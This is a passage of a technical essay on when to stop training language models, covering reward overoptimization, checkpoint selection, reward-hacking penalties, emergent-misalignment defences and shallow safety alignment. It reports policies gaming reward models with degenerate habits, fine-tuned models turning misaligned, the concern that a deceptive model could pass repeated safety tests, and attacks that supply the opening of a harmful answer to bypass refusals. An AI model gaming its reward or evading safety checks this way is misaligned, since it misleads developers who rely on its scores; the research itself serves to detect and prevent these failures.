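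Suppose training always moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. Inside the polytope, the path is a straight line in the proxy's uphill direction, and the true reward also rises if its own uphill direction is less than 90 degrees away. When the path meets a face, it has to turn and run along that face. The new direction still raises the proxy reward, but the true reward falls if the new direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward's uphill direction. The path may meet many faces, and the true reward may start to fall at any of these turns.

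A single prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C, is enough to show the effect. The coordinates are the probabilities of the three responses, and the polytope is a triangle. Let the proxy rewards of A, B and C be 2, 3 and −5, and their true rewards be 3, 2 and −5. The proxy correctly scores C far below the other two but ranks A and B in the wrong order.

| Point on the path | A | B | C | Proxy reward | True reward |
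|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| The path meets an edge | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 | 2.53 | 2.47 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

At first, the policy improves by both measures because the probability of C falls. Once that probability reaches zero, the only way to raise the proxy reward is to replace A with B, which makes the policy worse.

Karwowski and colleagues assume that the angle between the proxy $R_1$ and the true reward is at most $\theta$. They prove that training should stop at the first policy whose next move satisfies

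$$\frac{\Delta J}{\|\Delta\eta\|} < \|M R_1\| \sin\theta$$

Here $\Delta J$ is the rise in proxy reward from that move, $\Delta\eta$ is the change in the occupancy measure, and $M R_1$ is the part of the proxy reward that lies along directions in which a policy can move. The left-hand side is the proxy gain per unit of movement, which equals $\|M R_1\|\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the next move and the proxy's uphill direction. The true reward's uphill direction can be up to $\theta$ further from the move than the proxy's is, so the move might lower the true reward if $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently if $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$.

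If the proxy's norm $\|M R_1\|$ is 1, the threshold is 0.17 for an angle of 10 degrees and 0.5 for 30 degrees. The gains in this table are illustrative.

| Next move | Proxy gain per unit of movement | If $\theta$ is 10° | If $\theta$ is 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | Continue | Continue |
| Second | 0.70 | Continue | Continue |
| Third | 0.40 | Continue | Stop before this move |
| Fourth | 0.10 | Stop before this move | Already stopped |

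In the triangle, the angle between the two rewards is 13 degrees, which gives a threshold of 0.23 when the norm is 1. On the same scale, the proxy gain drops from 1 to 0.11 at the edge. This is below the threshold, so the rule stops there and keeps a true reward of 2.47. The paper's pseudocode appears to reverse this inequality, so implementations should use the version given here.

Along a path of steepest ascent, the proxy gain per unit of movement never increases. The stopping point is therefore the policy on the path with the best worst case over all true rewards of a given size within $\theta$ of the proxy. If the proxy in the triangle had been exactly right, though, stopping at the edge would have given up 0.47 of a possible reward of 3.

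### What the rule costs

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments such as grids, trees and randomly generated problems with up to 512 states. They varied how far the proxy was from the true reward and how strongly they optimized it. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented the fall every time, but the average loss of true reward ranged from 10% to 44%, depending on the environment.

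| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random problems | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20–21% | about 10% |
| Grids with rewards at the end points | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grids with a safe path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

In about four experiments out of five there was no fall to prevent, so stopping early could only lose reward or leave it unchanged. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the early-stopping rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

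### Why language models can't use the rule directly

For a language model, each state is a prompt plus the text written so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-token responses, so nobody can write down the occupancy measure. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from samples, which they say may be resource-intensive and noisy.

The distance would also be hard to interpret. A policy that switches from always giving one response to always giving another moves a distance of 1.41. If it instead switches from a million equally likely responses to a million different ones, it moves only 0.0014, although its behaviour has changed just as completely. For the same proxy gain, the gain per unit of distance would look a thousand times larger in the second case, for reasons unrelated to quality.

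The angle $\theta$ raises a similar problem. With a single prompt, $\cos\theta$ is the correlation between proxy and true reward across all possible responses, counted equally. An angle of 10 degrees means a correlation of 0.985, and 30 degrees means 0.87. Nearly all possible responses are random strings of tokens, so a correlation measured on ordinary responses doesn't give this angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating $\theta$ from the amount of training data or from expert judgements. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the policy may end up as bad as one trained without the rule. If it is too high, the policy is safe but training stops sooner than necessary. With an estimate of 60 degrees, for instance, training stops once the gain falls to 87% of its maximum.

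The geometry suggests that when proxy reward rises less and less with each unit of drift, the policy may have used up the improvements on which proxy and true reward agree. A developer could plot proxy reward against the square root of the KL divergence and evaluate more often when the curve flattens. Karwowski and colleagues did not test this on language models, and the theorem doesn't cover it because the theorem uses a different measure of distance.

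### The best-looking checkpoint is partly lucky

More frequent evaluation makes it easier to find a peak, but it also makes a false one more likely. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. That is about the error of a pass rate near 50% on 1,100 questions. The highest score will be about 2.8 points too high on average.

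| Checkpoints compared | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 2.8 points |
| 50 | 3.4 points |

Correlated errors reduce this bias. If every checkpoint answers the same questions, an unusually easy set raises all the scores and doesn't affect which checkpoint ranks first. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, the overestimate for 20 checkpoints falls to 1.4 points. A fresh test set removes the bias, provided the developer uses it only after choosing a checkpoint.

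Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the bias that comes from evaluating a checkpoint on the same questions used to choose it. In 75 SFT runs, most of them on mathematics, they repeatedly split the test questions in half, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used to choose it but only 0.05 points better on the other, so almost all of the apparent gain was luck.

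They also tested selection rules on separate validation data. The table shows how accurate the selected checkpoint was on new questions, relative to the last checkpoint, for 60 mathematical runs.

| Selection rule | Difference from the last checkpoint | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Most correct validation answers | +0.01 points | −0.33 to +0.35 |
| Most agreement with the other checkpoints' answers | +0.15 points | −0.08 to +0.37 |
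| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 points | −1.37 to −0.09 |

Enlarging the validation set from 32 to about 310 examples improved the first two rules by about 0.3 points, but neither clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint. Neither did so in 12 new runs on common-sense questions, even with 1,024 validation questions.

These were short runs on small datasets, and the median gap between the best and worst checkpoints was only 3.5 points. Choosing the right checkpoint matters much more when quality collapses. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, the largest policy's score on science questions fell by 17 points after its peak, far more than luck could explain. Chang and colleagues therefore give a good reason to distrust small differences between checkpoints, but not to keep the last checkpoint of every reinforcement learning run.

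### Choosing by reward score

Choosing a checkpoint by its reward score adds a bias that fresh prompts can't remove. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained policies with PPO to compare reward models. To counter overoptimization, they evaluated the policy on validation prompts every 200 steps and kept the checkpoint with the best reward score.

This protects against a run that collapses or does well only on its training prompts. But if the score comes from the reward model used to train the policy, the score keeps rising during overoptimization, so the method tends to select a late, overoptimized checkpoint. Testing on new prompts reveals scores that were high by chance, but the reward model will make the same systematic errors on those prompts. InstructGPT's developers also used a reward model to choose their SFT checkpoint, which was safer because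 SFT had not trained the model to raise that score.

Safety tests can lose their value in the same way. Commenting on the Claude 4 system card, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that testing many snapshots and adjusting the training until most tests pass amounts to an implicit stopping rule. The released model is then certain to pass those tests, so passing them is weaker evidence that it would behave well elsewhere. Some of the card's co-authors replied that they had not trained against a fixed set of tests, and that they gave less weight to tests whose results had guided training. One of them also argued that testing early snapshots helps, because a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some point in development. But they had not kept any test entirely unused until the end, and one agreed that repeated red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, raises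 many of the same concerns.

### A stopping procedure

The following procedure combines these signals. No one has tested it as a whole, and the evidence for its steps varies.

1. Before training, divide the evaluation prompts into one set for choosing a checkpoint and another for the final test. The results of Chang and colleagues directly support this separation. The size of each set is a matter of judgement and depends on how small a difference matters.

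2. Log the proxy reward and KL divergence at every step, and save checkpoints often. Evaluate more frequently when the reward jumps, when it flattens relative to the drift, or when a forecast says that hacking is near. These triggers are judgement. They should prompt an evaluation, not end the run by themselves.

3. At each evaluation, generate new responses to the same prompts and compare them with those of the best checkpoint so far. Use a judge that played no part in training, preferably from another model family, and have people check a sample. Experiments with stronger judges have shown that they can detect a peak the training reward hides. How often people need to check is less certain.

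4. Run behavioural tests and tests of old abilities on the same checkpoints, and read some of the training episodes. Anthropic's experience shows that such tests can catch real problems and also miss them. Set a limit in advance for each serious failure, and pause the run if a checkpoint exceeds it, even if average quality is still rising. The limits are judgement.

5. End the run after two consecutive falls in quality that are larger than the measurement error. The two-fall rule has worked in simulation, while the added margin for error is a statistical precaution. If computing time is cheap, continue for a few more evaluations to make sure that the fall is not temporary.

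6. Choose among the checkpoints that passed the behavioural tests. If several are too close to tell apart, take the one with the least drift in a reinforcement learning run. For a short SFT run, the last checkpoint is a reasonable default. Chang and colleagues' results support that default for tasks like theirs. The preference for less drift is judgement, based on its links with forgetting and overoptimization.

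7. Test the chosen checkpoint once on the reserved prompts, with human raters and outside testers if possible, and report that score instead of the one that won the selection. If the checkpoint fails and training resumes, use new prompts for the next final test, because the old ones have now influenced the choice.

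## When is stopping early the wrong remedy?

Early stopping can do no better than the best checkpoint in a run. If the reward favours the wrong responses, even that checkpoint may be far worse than what the same model could reach with a better reward. In the illustrative curves based on the law of Gao and colleagues, a more robust reward model raised the best gold reward well above the original curve's maximum. Stopping early also leaves the flaw in the reward, so the next run with the same reward will have the same problem.

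### Penalties written during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried to correct the reward while training continued. Their method, Dynalize, adds penalties to an ordinary preference reward model. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their reward scores. It looks for bad habits among the responses that scored above average for their prompt, and describes at most one new habit, such as asking several questions at once. A smaller model then checks every response against all the active penalties, and the reward becomes

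$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\,N_t(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $N_t$ is the number of penalties that the response triggers. Suppose two responses score 1.2 and 0.9, and the better-scoring one triggers one penalty. Its reward drops to 0.7, so training now favours the other. A penalty lapses when none of the sampled responses triggers it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks where no program can check the answer. In one, the model wrote replies in counselling conversations, and a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences scored them. In the other, it wrote short stories. Separate benchmarks measured quality, on a scale of 1 to 6 for counselling and 0 to 100 for stories.

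| Task | Reward | Best checkpoint | Average over steps 150–200 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while both benchmark scores peaked and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning traces for stories that mentioned the web forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

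The table also shows that stopping the ordinary runs at their best checkpoints would have preserved nearly three quarters of the advantage that the penalties gave at step 200. Early stopping would therefore have prevented most of the loss, but it could not have produced the higher peaks.

About half of the counselling advantage came from one of the benchmark's five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases. The penalties target those flaws directly, so the improvement in clinical quality is smaller than the total advantage. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmark, but two other judges gave Dynalize a similar or larger lead.

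### Repairing the reward model itself

Once developers have a list of exploits, they could retrain the reward model to reject them. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling. They added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000, each with a high-scoring response that triggered no penalty and a rejected response that triggered at least one. When they trained a new policy against the retrained model, quality again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and most of the policy's bad habits were new.

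The reward model's accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. One reason may be that the original reward model helped choose the preferred responses, so the new pairs could pass on any other errors it made.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) had more success by searching for exploits before the main run. They trained a separate policy to write responses that the target reward model scored highly but a second reward model scored very low. In each round, they added about 1,000 of these responses to the preference data as rejected examples. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

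A policy trained against the repaired reward model stayed better than the initial model for two to three times as many steps as usual. But its peak quality was only slightly higher, and the whole process took about three times as much compute as standard RLHF. This kind of repair is most useful to developers who can't measure quality often, because it makes the exact stopping point less important. It helps much less if a developer can already find the peak.

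Training an ordinary policy past its peak is a poor way to find these exploits. When Bukharin and colleagues continued one run to three times its best length, the resulting policy produced a successful attack for about 8% of prompts, compared with at least 99% for the policy trained to attack.

Other projects try to make the reward model safe to optimize without limiting how far the policy drifts from the reference model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to score cautiously, so that the policy needs no KL penalty. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies trained against hardened reward models drifted less, and a language-model judge preferred their answers.

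### Changing the training to prevent emergent misalignment

Stopping early is also a weak remedy when the harm appears as soon as the skill does. Schreiber and Goldstein's models, trained on reckless medical advice, became misaligned long before they had finished learning to give it. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, kept training to one epoch and changed the training method instead. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on insecure code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice. The table gives averages over the four subjects for the smaller model.

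| Defence | How it works | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | Penalizes departures from the original model's predictions | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Feature penalty | Penalizes changes in internal activity | 18.8% | 36.0% |
| Persona steering | Adds an "evil" direction to the model's activity during training, so the weights have less need to learn it | 0.8% | 22.8% |
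| Inoculation prompting | Tells the model during training that it is a malicious assistant | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| Random safe examples | Adds 5% more data from a general instruction dataset | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| Selected safe examples | Adds the 5% most likely to counter misalignment | 1.0% | 36.3% |

The last column shows whether the model still learned what its training data taught. A high figure is desirable only because a defence that blocks this learning may also block harmless learning.

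To select the safe examples, Kaczér and colleagues compared the loss of an aligned model, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$, with the average loss of several misaligned ones, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mis}}$. Each example $d$ gets the score

$$s_d = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{mis}}(d) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(d)}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(d) + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating. A high score means that a misaligned model finds the answer much less likely than an aligned one does, so training on it pushes against misalignment. They excluded refusals, which had made the models less coherent. The misaligned models came from other subjects than the one under test, so the method does not require knowing in advance what a customer will train on.

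The KL penalty has the same weakness as early stopping, since it limits how far the model moves regardless of direction. On medical advice, raising the penalty's strength from 0.03 to 0.3 cut misaligned general answers from 10.3% to zero, but it also cut misaligned medical answers from 52.5% to 6.6%.

Tests on harmless tasks showed the drawback more directly. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on arithmetic in which the plus and times signs were swapped. Accuracy reached 30% with ordinary fine-tuning and 36% with the selected examples, but with the KL penalty the model got nothing right. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, questions in Faroese, where accuracy was 44.6% with it and 41.6% without.

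Persona steering worked well in supervised training but failed in reinforcement learning. On school mathematics, GRPO alone raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. With steering added at the strength used in the other experiments, accuracy ended at 38%. A KL penalty of 0.1 lowered accuracy by only three points, and adding batches of random safe examples did not lower it at all.

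The selected examples therefore offered the best compromise, although they protected the larger model less well. They reduced its average misalignment from 30.3% to 4.5%, compared with 2.8% under the KL penalty. Most of these scores come from single runs, and there were only eight general questions, in three formats. The evaluation also didn't include prompts with cues from the training data, which can reveal misalignment that harmless examples have only hidden.

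### When a reliable reward justifies a longer run

If the reward is close to the real goal, stopping early may prevent further improvement. InstructGPT's supervised model kept improving long after its held-out loss had started to rise, and some reinforcement learning runs benefit from far more steps than usual.

Stopping early is most clearly the wrong remedy when the reward is hard to earn without doing the task. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trained models to write code that a proof checker could verify, with partial credit for proving some of the required properties. Reward and success on held-out problems rose together throughout training. On one task, the held-out success rate rose from 3.1% to 68.8%, and the strongest runs were still improving when the training budget ran out.

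NVIDIA's prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) extended training across mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 problems with automatically checked answers (Liu, Diao and colleagues, *Scaling Up RL*, 2025). The objective included a very small KL penalty (coefficient 0.0001) to keep the model's responses varied and the training stable.

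Even a small KL penalty can hinder a long run. As the policy moves away from the reference policy, the penalty grows until it dominates the loss and the updates shrink. Whenever validation scores fell or stopped improving, the team replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the current one and cleared the optimizer's stored averages. When they continued the first stage unchanged, the model's score on competitive programming dropped sharply.

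Average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles, though part of the puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format. The team also changed the data, the number of samples and the response length between stages, so the gains do not measure the effect of extra steps alone.

ProRL's successor, described in NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, resets the reference policy every 200 to 500 steps, or sooner if the divergence jumps or validation stalls, while keeping the optimizer's state. Each reset relaxes the limit on the policy's total drift. This makes sense when the policy is improving at the real task, but with a flawed reward it would remove a safeguard against overoptimization.

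Even with resets, progress slowed after about 3,000 steps. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* compared two ways to continue from that point.

| Responses sampled per prompt | Extra steps | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | – | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 | 535 | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
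| 512 | 134 | 123 | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
| 512 | 419 | 394 | 63.7 | 56.6 | 63.4 |

With more samples per prompt, the model improved more in less time, so the plateau did not mean it had nothing left to learn. But on a task with an exploitable check, more samples would also help the model find the exploit sooner, as Deng and colleagues observed.

### Longer runs can still have side effects

The open Olmo 3 models show that a longer run can bring both gains and losses. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers extended reinforcement learning for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from 750 to 2,300 steps, with more epochs over the same data. VentureBeat reports that this took 21 more days on 224 GPUs. AIML-TUDA's *Olmo 3.1 7B Think* describes a similar extension of the 7-billion-parameter model by a group at the Technical University of Darmstadt.

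| Average score | 32B, 750 steps | 32B, 2,300 steps | 7B, 1,500 steps | 7B, 3,350 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 68.3 | 81.0 | 64.9 | 71.5 |
| Safety | 68.8 | 83.6 | 70.7 | 74.5 |
| Open-ended chat | 74.2 | 69.1 | 52.1 | 41.6 |

The larger model also gained 5.6 points on a 2025 mathematics competition, and its developers stopped only because they ran out of compute. But its chat score fell back to where it had been before DPO. No stopping point would have given the best result on all three measures. A developer who cares about both chat and instruction following would do better to add a reward for chat quality than to give up the other gains by stopping early.

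Researchers disagree about what these longer runs teach. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reviews evidence that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to succeed on its first attempt, but that the original model solves more problems if it gets enough attempts. This suggests that training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, although prolonged training reportedly expands the range of problems a model can solve. Better reliability is useful either way, but a developer who needs a new ability shouldn't assume that more steps will supply it.

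### Is safety training too short?

The Olmo extensions raised safety scores, but this may not mean that developers usually stop safety training too soon, because safety did not improve steadily across earlier stages of the 7-billion-parameter models. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often the released checkpoints gave unsafe answers on two benchmarks.

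| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct version after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct version after all training | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Reasoning version after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Reasoning version after all training | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT brought most of the improvement, and DPO made both versions less safe. A later checkpoint therefore isn't always safer, though these figures don't isolate the effect of duration because the stages used different data and objectives.

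A more serious concern is that safety training may change only the first few words of a response. A model can then refuse a harmful request but comply if an attacker supplies the opening of a harmful answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests this might happen because pretrained models tend to continue a response the way it began, so training can produce full refusals just by changing the opening.

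Suppose a model starts a refusal 1% of the time but completes 99% of the refusals it starts. The opening then contributes 4.6 to the loss on a refusal, and the rest contributes 0.01. Once the model has learned the opening, almost no loss remains, and further epochs on the same refusals teach it very little about recovering from a harmful start.

Changing how the model trains can help. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presented the training examples in stages and measured how far training reduced the log-probability of each token in unsafe responses. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average reduction was 9.0, which made a typical unsafe token about 8,100 times less likely than in the unaligned model. Under standard training, the reduction was 3.3, or about 27 times less likely. The staged models were also better at resisting attacks that supplied the opening of a harmful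 answer.

None of these experiments varied the number of steps alone, so they don't show that short training causes shallow safety. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on as few as 10 adversarial examples can undo a model's safety training, and describes deep alignment as an open problem.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What the developer needs to know | Main cost | Failure it addresses |
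|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | True quality at several checkpoints | Evaluations, and any later gains | Harm that appears after most of the benefit |
| KL penalty | A trustworthy reference policy and a suitable strength | Slower learning of unfamiliar behaviour | General drift from the reference policy |
| Smaller learning rate | How closely the model should fit the data | More steps for the same fit | Forgetting and other side effects of large updates |
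| More preference data | Which responses the current data covers poorly | Labelling, for gains that grow slowly | Gaps and random errors in the reward model |
| Repaired reward | Examples of the flaw, or a model that can spot it | Checking every response, or retraining the reward model | Exploits that people or models can recognize |
| Added safe examples | A trusted source of good answers | About 5% more training | Narrow training that spreads to other behaviour |

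Like early stopping, a KL penalty or a smaller learning rate doesn't change the reward. A smaller learning rate removed most of GPT-4o's misalignment, but a policy that learns slowly from an exploitable check can still learn to exploit it. More preference data corrects the reward only if the new labels don't share the old labels' biases, such as a preference for long answers.

If the best checkpoint is good enough, keeping it is easier than any repair. If it falls short and independent evaluations are still improving at the end of the run, more steps are worth trying. If quality has already peaked below the required level, the developer has to change the reward, the data or how the model explores. The new run will still need monitoring, because the counselling score slipped after its peak even with Dynalize's penalties.
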